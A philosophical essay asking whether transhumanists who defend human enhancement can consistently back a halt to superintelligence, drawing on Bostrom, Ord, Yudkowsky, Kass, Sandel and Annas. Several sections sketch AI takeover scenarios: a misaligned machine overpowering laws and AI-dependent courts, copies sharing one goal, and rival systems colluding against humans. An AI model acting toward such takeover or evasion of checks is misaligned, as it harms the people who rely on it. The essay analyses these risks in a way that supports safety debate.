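# How transhumanists who defend human enhancement argue for halting superintelligence

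## The enhancement debate and the warning about superintelligence

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to extend their lives and abilities well beyond present human limits. In the 2000s, its academic defenders argued against critics who wanted broad legal bans on such uses, including the genetic alteration of future children. Some of these defenders now argue that governments should stop anyone from building superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. This looks inconsistent because they want the ban out of fear of a being greater than ourselves, which they once told their critics was a poor reason to prohibit a technology.

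Defending human enhancement while arguing for a halt to superintelligence may be inconsistent. That depends on what the critics of enhancement objected to and why a transhumanist would fear a superintelligent machine.

### The terms of the dispute

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes transhumanism as an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment. In this account, transhumanists think people should be free to choose which enhancements they use (morphological freedom) and parents should be free to choose how they have children (reproductive freedom). Bostrom also allows for action against concrete threats, and says that one can support strict regulation of bioweapons while promoting genetic enhancement. So wanting to ban one particular technology does not by itself contradict transhumanism.

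Bioconservatives oppose using technology to alter human nature, and they often call for broad bans. They have little else in common. Bostrom calls dividing the debate into two camps crude, and he notes that some bioconservatives start from something like religious feeling and others from secular political theory.

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human can reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities, which are healthspan (staying healthy, active and productive), cognition, and emotion (enjoying life and responding fittingly to events and people). Someone with an ordinary mind who was still vigorous at 170 would therefore qualify.

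This definition sets no condition about ancestry, so read literally it would include a superintelligent machine. A transhumanist therefore cannot resolve the puzzle by pointing out that the machine is not human. The 2005 paper rules out this answer even more firmly, because in it Bostrom asks for moral recognition of everyone who needs it, "flesh or silicon".

The fear of machines is mostly about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its makers or humanity intend. *More Was Possible*, Collier's critical 2025 review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, sets out the starkest form of the argument. In this argument, an AI that is better than people at AI research improves itself, and each improved version does the same until one system exceeds all of humanity in every mental ability. By then, whatever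 values its programmers tried to give it will have warped beyond recognition. Keeping humans alive is unlikely to be the most efficient way for the system to achieve its goals, even though it bears them no malice. Philosophers call such a danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what the future could hold. Collier thinks the claim of sudden runaway improvement is badly under-argued, and many researchers who take the danger seriously expect slower progress with more chances to correct mistakes.

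### What the bioconservatives objected to

Bioconservatives wanted similar bans for different reasons. Some held that altering human nature degrades it, others that doing so destroys the basis of equal rights, and others that altered beings would endanger everyone else.

Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, made the argument from degradation in a 2003 essay for The New Atlantis, *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*. He first sets aside the usual objections. He argues that free people accept safety risks for things they want, and that "the big issues have nothing to do with safety". He also argues that complaining that the rich may get enhancements first presupposes that enhancements are worth having. Social pressure to conform worries him more, but he thinks that even a safe, fairly shared and freely chosen enhancement would be troubling.

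Kass worries about the effect on human activity. Someone who masters fear by facing frightening things can see how the effort led to the courage, but a drug for fearlessness would change her in a way that has no intelligible connection with anything she did, and Kass does not think it would give her courage at all. Since he follows Aristotle in locating happiness in activity, he concludes that someone altered in this way throughout life would lose the happiness the alterations were meant to improve. His argument rests on a claim about nature that is more careful than his opponents sometimes allow. He grants that nature's gifts include smallpox and malaria, and says that our given nature can guide us only if something in it is good, such as natural procreation or the human life cycle with its rise and decline. If so, trying to turn a man into more than a man might dehumanise him, just as turning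 him into a cockroach would.

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) imagines that cloning is no riskier than ordinary conception, and that gene therapy for stronger muscles is as safe as hard training and open to everybody. He finds that an objection remains in each case. He objects to the attitude behind enhancement, a "drive to mastery" that leaves no room for seeing human talents as gifts. His main example is parenthood. Parents don't choose their children as they choose their friends, and he thinks that accepting a child they did not design teaches them a humility they would otherwise lack.

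Sandel also offers a secular reason to care. People pool their risks through insurance because they don't know who will fall ill. He argues that the successful owe something to the unlucky for a related reason, which is that they did not earn their genes. If people had picked their talents, the fortunate might come to feel that they owed nothing, though he admits that this is speculative. No safety trial could answer Sandel's or Kass's objections, because both men assumed from the start that the trial would succeed.

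Francis Fukuyama objects to transhumanism on political grounds. In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight writers to name the idea most dangerous to humanity, and Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, chose the movement. He argues that advanced societies slowly came to accept that simply being human entitles a person to equal rights, because they believed that all people share an essence that outweighs differences of colour, beauty and even intelligence. In his view, transhumanists propose to modify that essence. Once some people have done so, it is unclear what rights they will claim over those left behind, and the others may feel that they have to follow. Bostrom (2004) replied within months in *Transhumanism: The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*

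He adds a separate argument from ignorance. He says human traits are linked, so that without aggression people could not defend themselves, and without jealousy they would not love. Anyone who alters one trait therefore alters others, with results that nobody can foresee. Unlike the equality argument, this one does not need the premise about a shared essence, which transhumanists deny. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about AI. As Collier explains, they stress that developers grow AI systems through an opaque training process and cannot write morals into them by hand.

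In 2002, the health lawyer George Annas and two colleagues warned that altered and unaltered humans might try to enslave or exterminate one another. This objection from danger is the bioconservative argument that most resembles what transhumanists now say about machines.

Bostrom later sorted such objections by level. His 2008 paper separates claims that creating posthumans would be too risky, too costly or bad for society from claims that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones, or that we could not benefit from becoming posthuman. Annas's objections and most of Fukuyama's concern harm to society, while Kass and Sandel question whether enhancement is worth having at all. Bostrom answers only the doubts about worth in that paper, and sets aside risks and social consequences while calling them "obviously important". One could therefore accept the whole paper and still fear a superintelligent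 machine. That fear is harder to reconcile with the rest of the transhumanist literature, including Bostrom's own 2005 paper, which did answer the argument from danger.

### The main thinkers

Bostrom has been in both debates almost from the start. Khatchadourian (2015) recounts in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile, that Bostrom joined a transhumanist discussion group in 1996, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association the next year, and in 2014 published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller warning that humanity might engineer its own extinction. His latest position is less cautious than that history suggests. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs only the interests of people already alive and concludes that on many assumptions the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns in a note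 to the forum version that the paper leaves out other factors that bear on which timeline would be best all things considered.

Bostrom thanked Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, among others, for comments on the 2005 defence of posthumans. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, an aim he later reversed. He now regards superintelligence as almost certain doom and wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI.

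Nate Soares joined that institute in 2014 and is now its president. He and Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Collier reports that the book proposes making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Soares and Yudkowsky still support enhancement. Bostrom notes that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the planet through the transition, and that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

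Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, belonged to the same 1990s discussion group as Bostrom and later worked at his Oxford institute. He has defended morphological freedom, and he wrote with Bostrom about the possibility of copying human minds into computers. Bostrom thanks him for comments on the 2026 paper, but that doesn't indicate whether he supports a halt.

In 2006, Bostrom and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who later wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, criticized status quo bias in objections to cognitive enhancement. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord called for a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable agreement between the United States and China. He thinks a runaway intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible enough to prepare for. His median estimate for when AI will be capable of taking over the world is 2038.

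They differ in substance as well as tone. Yudkowsky and Soares treat extinction as nearly certain, while Ord argues that he cannot rule out the danger and that no one has a mandate to proceed. Bostrom would accept a substantial chance of catastrophe, at least on behalf of people now living, in return for the cures a superintelligence might bring. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, counts Bostrom's paper as AI accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

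Other transhumanists oppose any halt, a view with a long history in the movement. Khatchadourian describes how the Extropians, a libertarian strain whose discussion group Bostrom joined, advocated artificial superintelligence as a means of eliminating disease, suffering and even death. Anyone who still sees superintelligence this way would regard a ban on it as a ban on the most powerful enhancement technology.

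### "Not never, but not yet"

"Not never, but not yet" is a convenient label for the view that humanity should build superintelligence someday, but only once stated conditions are met. It fits Ord's position reasonably well. Wiblin explains that Ord prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause implies that development resumes automatically, whereas under a moratorium society must first decide that there is a compelling case for lifting the ban. Ord thinks nobody has established that creating superintelligence would be safe, or that anyone has the legitimacy to do it.

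The label "not yet" fits Yudkowsky and Soares more loosely. Their proposed treaty has no end date, and they imply a "yet" only when they discuss the distant future. Bostrom proposes a brief pause before deployment, which is "not yet" in the most literal sense, but he wants development to go fast until then.

Ord also argues that a change in moral norms could do what inspection alone cannot, and his main example comes from the enhancement debate. Around 1900, he says, all kinds of intellectuals assumed that people would redesign their descendants as soon as they knew how. The ability arrived, but nobody is using it, because people "stopped wanting to do it". He offers this as evidence that a norm can hold against strong incentives, and he need not think this particular norm is right. Still, Ord once argued against bias in the case against enhancement, and the restraint he now presents as a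 model is very like what the bioconservatives were asking for.

### Ground, scope and exit

To tell whether accepting a warning about AI means conceding the bioconservatives' case, it helps to ask what the warning is based on, what it covers, and when it would no longer apply.

Whether the warning shares a premise with bioconservatism depends on the reasons behind it. One test is to suppose, as Kass and Sandel did for enhancement, that the safety problem is solved and everyone knows it. If a transhumanist would then drop the objection to superintelligence, the objection was about danger. A transhumanist who would keep it on the grounds that machines are unnatural, that human nature deserves protection as it stands, or that a non-human mind could have no worth has conceded the central bioconservative claim. Ord's demand for legitimacy would also survive the test, but it concerns who may decide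 for everyone, not the sanctity of human nature.

Sharing Annas's premise would be a smaller concession, but still a real one. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom likes to compare people with gorillas, since both are primates but one dominates the planet and the other is near annihilation. The comparison expresses a fear of what a more capable species does to a less capable one. A transhumanist who holds this fear about machines but dismissed it about altered humans should explain how the two cases differ.

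A defender of human enhancement can consistently call for a halt to superintelligence only if the premise behind the halt, applied evenly, doesn't condemn enhancement too. The rule "Create no being more capable than yourself until someone proves it safe" would forbid a superintelligent machine, but it would also forbid parents from having a child much cleverer than they are. Anyone who relies on that rule has conceded the case for broad bans, even if they still defend morphological freedom. A rule limited to beings that could overpower everyone else would allow almost all enhancement. Consistency matters most for Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to halt superintelligent machines while engineering human geniuses.

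The question of exit is whether the warning includes a condition for ending the ban, and whether anyone could meet it. Fukuyama says people will *never* be able to anticipate the results of altering a key human trait, so on his argument no amount of research would help. An AI critic who said the same about machine minds would be asking for a permanent ban, even if they called it a delay. They would be accepting the bioconservatives' remedy without sharing their view of human nature. The ban would also be permanent in effect if nobody could check whether its condition had been met, or if its proponents would tighten the condition whenever somebody came close to meeting it.

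## Bostrom's 2005 defence of posthumans and its exception for superintelligence

Bostrom wrote *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* in 2005 to oppose bans on human enhancement, but in one paragraph he asks for strict conditions on creating a superintelligence. Those conditions need a justification that doesn't undermine his replies to the bioconservatives.

### Whether posthumans would be degraded

Bostrom distinguishes two fears. One is that becoming posthuman would be degrading and so harm the people who did it. The other is that posthumans would threaten ordinary humans.

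Bostrom takes Kass as the main example of the fear of degradation. Kass had predicted that mastering our own nature would leave us feeble and contented, like the characters in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom replies that those characters are not posthuman. They live no longer than we do, and their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them and conditioned them not to want independence. He reads the novel as a warning about states that cripple their citizens, and he thinks the best protection is to leave decisions about enhancement to individuals and parents. He grants that some alterations would be debasing, but denies that we can identify these by what is natural, because murder and racism are as natural to us as anything Kass admires.

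Bostrom then distinguishes dignity as moral status, the inalienable right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence, which people have in very different degrees. He thinks a posthuman could have both. Fukuyama feared that granting equal status to new kinds of people would take it away from others, but Bostrom points out that Western societies extended full status to women, non-white people and propertyless men without anyone else losing theirs. He also thinks posthumans might surpass the best humans in excellence. If some of them degraded themselves instead, he would respond with education and persuasion, as we do now when people make bad choices.

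Charles Rubin, a political scientist critical of transhumanism, doubts that the two meanings would stay separate. In *Human Dignity and the Future of Man* (2009), he predicts that the enhanced would become a new aristocracy and treat everyone else with pity and condescension. The religious magazine First Things, in *Transhumanists and "Human Dignity"*, objected to the power that genetic enhancement would give parents, arguing that a child can give up piano lessons but might never escape a musical talent her parents had built into her genes. The First Things reply does not mention Bostrom's paragraph on superintelligence.

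Bostrom's defence of posthuman dignity does not answer the objection that posthumans could be dangerous. In his 2004 answer to Fukuyama, he imagines a visitor from outer space who is conscious and capable of moral choice, and says that we would surely not deny her moral status for lacking a human essence. He is right, but she might still have come to conquer us. Similarly, a superintelligent machine could deserve full respect and also kill everyone.

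### The prediction of slavery and slaughter

In the law review article *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) argue that human cloning would inevitably lead people to try to make "better" children by altering the cloned cell. If they succeeded, a new species or subspecies would emerge, and it would probably regard ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans might see this coming and attack first. Their fear of posthumans would be enough to cause this, even if the posthumans were not hostile.

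Annas and colleagues call species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction, and they drafted an international treaty to ban such experiments. Two of their claims don't depend on the prediction of violence. The first is that no scientist or company has the moral warrant to redesign humans, and that only a body representing everyone on the planet should decide. The second is that the burden of proof should fall on those who would go ahead. They think the only way to put it there is to outlaw the activity, so that its supporters must change the law before they begin.

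They offer little evidence that violence would follow. The scenario comes from the biologist Lee Silver, who predicted a division between the "GenRich" and "the naturals", and from a series of novels by Nancy Kress. They do explain why they expect a division, dismissing the idea that everyone would get genetic improvements because, by their estimate, fewer than a tenth of the world's people had access to modern medical care.

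### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom concedes that in any society, one group might decide to enslave or slaughter another. He says this is why modern societies have laws and the power to enforce them. These institutions already work among people who differ greatly in strength, health and talent, and he sees no reason why adding some enhanced people should break them.

He also doubts that enhancement would produce two species. People would modify themselves in different ways and to different degrees, so they would form a continuum that overlapped with the unmodified. He thinks there would be no clear division between the two groups, which a war between them would require.

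Bostrom says that even where a line divides people, groups rarely attack each other along it. The tallest 90 percent of the population could kill or enslave the shortest tenth, but they don't. He concludes that a well-organized society can hold together despite containing many possible coalitions that could exterminate everybody else. The example offers limited reassurance, because people don't organize themselves by height but have often done so by race and religion, with the results that Annas and colleagues describe. Enhancement might turn out to be more like race, and Bostrom himself expects that modified people could face stigma and discrimination. If so, peace would depend on the institutions.

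Bostrom also replies that specific dangers, such as bioweapons, need their own rules, and that inequality is a social problem that calls for social remedies.

Recent work supports the idea of a continuum. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, asks what it would take for genome editing to produce a separate human species. Any two people differ at about three million positions in their DNA, and a modern human and a Neanderthal differ at roughly three times as many. She sets the threshold for a new species at six million differences and thinks enhancement is very unlikely to reach it. Even six million might not be enough, since humans and Neanderthals had fertile children together.

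An end to interbreeding between two groups matters more for forming a species, and it can happen fast. On one Galápagos island it took two generations, after finches from elsewhere mated with local birds and the locals would not mate with their large-beaked young. Kornienko can imagine enhanced people so attractive that they lose interest in everyone else, but she doubts that this would prevent every mixed marriage. Scientists could deliberately make the groups infertile with each other, but parents would gain nothing from it. Parents would also want different traits for their children, such as musical talent, strength or kindness, so the enhanced would not share one set of genes. She concludes that only a totalitarian state in full control of reproduction could create a separate species.

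This answers the claim about species well, but the claim about violence less well, because people have enslaved and killed members of their own species throughout history. On violence, Kornienko cites mathematicians and professional basketball players, who are far above average in some respect but have not started supremacist movements. But neither group could win a war against everyone else, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how a group that could win would behave.

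### The exception

Bostrom then considers someone who intends to create, "or turn themselves into", a being so capable that it alone, or a small group like it, could take over the planet. He says this will not happen soon, but that superintelligent machines might raise the concern in a few decades. He argues that the creator would have to ensure that the being was free of psychopathic tendencies and had humane inclinations. For example, an AI programmer should have to "make a strong case" that launching a supposedly friendly superintelligence would be safer than the alternative.

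Bostrom's demand is weaker than a ban. A programmer needs only a strong case that launching the machine is safer than not launching it, not proof that the machine is safe. A fairly dangerous machine could meet that standard if a rival were about to launch a worse one. Bostrom also doesn't say who would judge the case, or what would happen to a programmer who went ahead without one. But the rule has the same effect as a halt for as long as nobody can make a strong case. A convincing argument about safety would end that halt, and supporting the rule does not require thinking that machines are unnatural.

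### The replies applied to a superintelligent machine

The reply about institutions does not hold for such a machine. Laws restrain strong people because the police, the courts and the army are together stronger than any one of them, and because even a brilliant criminal has to sleep and rely on accomplices. Citizens can be very unequal as long as none of them is as strong as all the others combined, but a being that could take over the planet is, by definition, at least that strong.

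Rubin made nearly the same point about posthumans. In a later essay, Bostrom had imagined beings with complete power over themselves who would choose to be gentle. In *Commentary on Bostrom*, Rubin (2009) replied that merciful kings and conquerors have always had outside reasons for mercy, such as religious duty or the thought that their luck might change. Bostrom's posthumans would have no such reasons, and Rubin thought it utopian to expect them to hold back. An advocate of halting AI could use his argument almost unchanged.

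Weaker parties may have some leverage over stronger ones even without law. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes that no third party could enforce agreements between humans and an AI, and that the AI is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than we are. Even then, the AI would benefit from limiting what it took, because unrestrained plunder would make people flee and reduce its future income. If people could not flee, they could threaten to produce only enough to live on, which would make plunder unprofitable. The argument is sound as long as the AI has a use for what people produce. An AI with its own factories might not, in which case the threat to produce less would not deter it.

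*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) predicts that AI agents will be subject to the law and also help to write and enforce it, and that they will both strengthen and undermine legal institutions. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) asks whether human law would remain sovereign. Courts and police that depended on AI would be a poor check on an AI that could outwit or influence them.

The continuum argument does not apply to machines either. Enhanced people would have unenhanced parents, cousins and spouses, and they would differ from one another because their parents wanted different things. An AI has no human relatives, and its maker can run thousands of copies of one system, which would have the uniformity that Kornienko thinks enhanced children would lack. If AI improved slowly, there would be many systems of intermediate ability, and people might use the weaker ones to watch the stronger. But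 those intermediate systems would all be machines, and humans would still be at one end of the continuum.

To form a coalition, the tallest 90 percent would have to find one another, agree on a plan and trust each other to carry it out. A single superintelligence would not need anyone's agreement, and its copies would start with the same goals. The reply is somewhat stronger if several rival systems exist, since they might keep each other in check, but they might also find it easier to bargain with each other than with us.

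Only the last reply, that specific dangers call for specific rules, still holds, and the exception for superintelligence applies it. But this principle is harder to apply to superintelligence than to bioweapons. A government can ban a weaponized virus and fund a gene therapy because they are different products. The ability that might let a superintelligence cure ageing could be the same one that would let it take control. A rule against the danger would then have to forbid the benefit too, at least until someone learned to separate them.

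Bostrom's argument also depends on people being able to correct mistakes. The philosopher Hans Jonas had objected that genetic engineers would hold power over defenceless descendants. Bostrom answers that the descendants would have better technology than ours and could undo whatever they disliked. That answer is reasonable for a gene that makes people taller, but it does not apply to a takeover by a hostile machine, because nobody could undo anything afterwards.

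### A threshold of power, or Annas's argument again

Bostrom's exception for superintelligence follows from his own reasons for tolerance. His permissive replies all assume that no individual or small group can defeat everyone else. Most of them fail where that assumption fails, and that is where he places the exception. He could be accused of accepting Annas's reasoning as soon as the frightening being is a machine, but his exception covers any being with enough power, including a human who has changed herself. Annas and colleagues instead draw the line at any inheritable genetic modification, which would forbid parents to remove a disease from their family.

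Above the threshold, Bostrom accepts that a being's power to destroy us is a reason to restrict its creation before it has done anything wrong, and he puts the burden of proof on the creator, as Annas and colleagues do. He disagrees with them about facts, rejecting their confidence that violence is predictable and their belief that genetic enhancement would produce such power. A transhumanist who accepts the exception therefore has to treat the bioconservative argument from danger as a reasonable argument applied to the wrong technology, and can no longer dismiss it as a confusion about human dignity.

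Ord's demand for legitimacy is even closer to the position of Annas and colleagues, who made the same demand in 2002 about redesigning the human species. In his 2005 paragraph, Bostrom asks the programmer for an argument about safety but does not require the public's consent.

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar accepted less enhancement than Bostrom. He had defended enhancement against Kass in a 2004 book, *Liberal Eugenics*, but by the time he wrote *Humanity's End* (reviewed in Bronstein (2010), *Book review*), he accepted only enhancements that kept people within the range of the best unmodified humans. He thought that if posthumans were as far from us as we are from chimpanzees, moral reciprocity would be impossible, and they might use us as mere means, for instance in medical experiments. He applied the same reasoning to AI, and warned that even a machine programmed to be friendly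 might find good reasons to eliminate humanity.

Agar's view is consistent because it treats humans and machines alike, but it gives up most of what transhumanists want. Someone who lived for five hundred years in perfect health would be far outside the present human range but still unable to overpower the police, so Bostrom's threshold would not rule her out. His threshold is better if the worry is conquest, while Agar's makes more sense for someone who also values, as Agar does, a way of life that only humans roughly like us can share.

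Agar's critics have also disputed whether the losses he fears would justify prevention. According to Bronstein, Agar answers charges of prejudice by distinguishing racism, which harms existing people, from a bias against beings who do not exist yet. This distinction also helps the case for halting AI, since a machine that is never built isn't wronged, but it doesn't help the case for stopping people from enhancing themselves, because those people already exist.

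### An enhanced human above the threshold

Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom says that a liberal democracy should normally restrict morphological freedom only when someone abuses it to harm another person. But his exception would cover a woman who could raise her own intelligence until she could outwit every government on earth. She would have to make her case before enhancing herself, even though she had harmed nobody. Morphological freedom therefore has an upper limit in Bostrom's account, though he doesn't describe it that way.

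She would have some advantages over an AI in making the case, because people have known her for decades and her feelings evolved in the same way as theirs. But the technology that enlarged her mind might also change her feelings. In a 2007 exchange about Agar, James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, asked whether it would be acceptable for posthumans to remove all fellow-feeling for mere humans (Hughes and Bostrom (2007), in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*). He thought that the need to preserve a capacity for solidarity would have to limit what people may become. Bostrom added that a posthuman of superior intelligence might be morally corrupt. Neither man assumed that greater intelligence brings kindness, and the warning about AI depends on the same doubt.

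Hughes hopes to protect ordinary humans by giving equal rights to all persons, whether human, posthuman or machine. The blog post *Citizen Cyborg* (2011) reports Agar's doubt that new moral ideals of this kind would change behaviour, and notes that slavery continued well after thinkers had rejected it. An alternative is to improve the character of the enhanced along with their abilities. *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?* replies to Agar that ordinary humans may prevent the existence of enhanced people only if those people would do them wrongful harm, which morally enhanced people probably would not. This argument is persuasive if someone can verify the moral enhancement. An AI programmer faces the same difficulty, and a mistake above the threshold would be just as hard to correct.

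How soon this could matter depends on what gene editing can do. *Heritable polygenic editing*, a study of changing many genes at once, reports modelling in which edits produce human traits many standard deviations from the average, beyond any ever observed, without adding new genetic material. So Kornienko may be right that enhanced people would not be a separate species, but a few of them could still be extraordinary. However, a gene-edited child takes about twenty years to grow up and cannot copy herself, which gives everyone else time to respond. In September 2026, making gene-edited babies was still illegal, and Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reported that a New York startup, Origin Genomics, was trying to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

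The threshold also depends on how clever everyone else is. If almost everyone became cleverer at about the same pace, no one would gain the power to defeat the rest. *Weak transhumanism* recommends something like this, with many moderate enhancements over a long period and nearly everyone taking part. Annas and colleagues raised the question of whether nearly everyone could take part when they discussed access to medicine, and the answer affects safety as well as fairness.

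A human mind copied into a computer would be a harder case. It would originally be an enhanced person, but its owner could run thousands of copies at high speed, and the copies together might be able to take over the planet. Bostrom's rule would require as strong a justification for launching it as for launching an AI. A transhumanist who wants to stop the AI but allow the copied mind would need evidence that a decent person would stay decent with that much power.

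## Whether a halt fails the test for status quo bias

People who dislike a change can usually find a danger to cite against it. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspected that this explained much of the opposition to human enhancement, and they devised a test for it. Ord now wants a moratorium on superintelligence, so it is fair to apply the same test to his proposal.

### The test and the replies it allows

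Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. Part of their evidence is a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with the more reliable service, about 60 percent wanted to keep it, and fewer than 6 percent wanted the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with the less reliable service, 58 percent wanted to keep it, and fewer than 6 percent wanted the more reliable service.

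Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe, affordable genetic treatment that raises intelligence. Critics had argued that it would do more harm than good, because cleverer people might get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence instead. Hardly any would say yes, so they must think that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a little more and a little less would both be worse. Very few of the possible levels can be optimal, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were one of them. Anyone who rejects both an increase and a decrease has to explain why the present level is best. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

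Bostrom and Ord accept that there is sometimes a good explanation for keeping the status quo. Evolution has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body, and someone could argue the same about the brain. They reply that the brain evolved when people didn't read or do arithmetic and food was too scarce to support a larger brain, and that evolution selects for reproduction rather than good lives. Another explanation is that the transition would be too disruptive, which might justify the United States in keeping its old units even if metric ones are better. Enhancement would also be disruptive, since schools would need new curricula, but society would go through the change once and keep the benefits permanently.

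A critic could also appeal to risk. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty includes the chance of unexpected gains, just as a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen literature or music. A critic who holds a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist, might say that we have no duty to create cleverer people just because their lives would be better. Bostrom and Ord reply that existing people would gain from a cleverer younger generation that could find cures and look after them in old age.

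Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test takes all four replies into account. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. A new gene therapy permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, and surely people should take it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone cleverer than before. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this. Leaving the water alone has the same result as taking the therapy if there had never been any poison, so taking it then would have been good too. Anyone who refuses to poison the water again has already weighed the risks and the burdens of the transition, and has decided that they aren't enough to justify preventing the gain in intelligence.

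### Applying the test to AI

The test can be applied to the greatest intelligence on Earth, meaning the ability of the most capable mind, whether human or machine. Advocates of a halt think that raising it to superintelligence would have bad consequences. Those who would be glad to see today's strongest AI systems weakened can pass the test, because they can say that lowering it would be good. Bostrom and Ord say that Sandel may pass for a similar reason, since he seems to think parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they do now.

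An advocate of a halt who also opposes lowering AI ability has to explain why it should stay at its current level. The argument from evolution doesn't help, because the ability of this year's best AI system depends on how much money and computing power developers happened to have, not on natural selection.

But the advocate does not have to claim that the present level is best. Superintelligence would be an enormous jump, and Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that their test is less decisive for very large changes, because a parameter is more likely to have a local optimum within a wide range of values than within a narrow one. As AI improved, the consequences might get better for a while and then become much worse, for instance once a system could overpower everyone else. The test is therefore a much greater problem for someone who would freeze AI at exactly its present ability than for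 someone who would allow modest improvements but forbid superintelligence.

AI also differs from human intelligence because it keeps improving unless someone stops it. Bostrom and Ord point out that "status quo" can mean either the present level or the outcome if we don't intervene. The two are roughly the same for human intelligence, but not for AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes a supporter of a slowdown saying that we are "on track for this really scary status quo". A halt would keep AI at its present level but change its present course, so status quo bias could affect either side. Someone who opposes a halt mainly because companies are already building these systems may be biased.

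The double reversal test needs an event that would lower AI capability. Suppose a change in the Sun's activity causes errors in computer chips everywhere, making every AI system worse. Engineers find a training method that permanently improves the systems just enough to make up for the errors. Most people would probably welcome it, because hospitals and businesses rely on AI. Years later, the Sun is about to return to normal, which will make the systems better than they have ever been. Should governments damage the chips to prevent this?

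If the systems were about to become slightly better, damaging the chips would seem as absurd as poisoning the water again, and anyone who favoured it should suspect themselves of bias. It would not seem absurd if the systems were about to become superintelligent, because nobody would have any experience of such minds, whereas we have a fair idea of what slightly cleverer people are like. But if researchers had learned during the years of solar trouble to check reliably whether an AI's aims were safe, there would be much less reason to interfere, even though the jump to superintelligence would be just as large and only our knowledge would have changed.

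Another of Bostrom and Ord's footnotes is harder for the advocate to answer. They imagine the poisoning happening many times, leaving people a little cleverer after each round, and ask at which round anyone should have refused. The solar trouble could likewise recur until many small improvements added up to superintelligence, and the advocate would have to choose a round at which to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why the choice is difficult. It says that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, and it proposes conservative limits to reduce the risk of overshooting. This uncertainty is a good reason to stop early, but it is also compatible with continuing slowly and checking after each round.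 The slowdown that Axios describes is closer to the slower approach, since it would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

### Objecting to the transition

A safety researcher can best answer the charge of bias by saying that superintelligence may well be better than what we have now, but nobody should try to build it with present knowledge. The draft treaty takes this position by opposing only the "premature" creation of superintelligence. Its drafters argue that a long pause would give humanity time to be careful, and that even five years might not be enough.

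This answer combines the replies from transition costs and from risk, and both are stronger for AI than for enhancement. Bostrom and Ord played down the transition costs of enhancement because society would bear them once and benefit permanently. If the transition to superintelligence caused extinction, nobody would be left to benefit. On risk, they said that uncertainty counts against a change only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. An opponent of the halt can fairly add that we may be as bad at imagining the benefits of superintelligence as *Australopithecus* was at imagining music. But a temporary halt would only postpone those benefits, and waiting is better if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by enough to outweigh the harm from delay, which includes the deaths of people whom the technology might have saved.

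Ord also requires that someone have the legitimacy to proceed. The reversal test does not cover that requirement, because in their paper on the test Bostrom and Ord assess only consequences. They leave open that a change with good consequences might still be wrong.

### Whether a bioconservative can give the same answer

Germline editing makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants can inherit. An opponent could say they have nothing against healthier or cleverer people and object only to editing embryos before anyone understands the consequences. Kass and Sandel cannot give this answer, because they objected even to enhancements that worked. Annas and colleagues could give it, and so could anyone who accepts Fukuyama's argument from ignorance but thinks the ignorance might end.

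In *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring*, Browne and Clarke (2019) consider the objection that attempts to improve people will make things worse. They think the objection justifies caution but not an absolute ban, and that people should oppose a particular enhancement when its risks outweigh its benefits. By that standard, someone could consistently oppose superintelligence and allow germline editing if the risks of the two differ enough.

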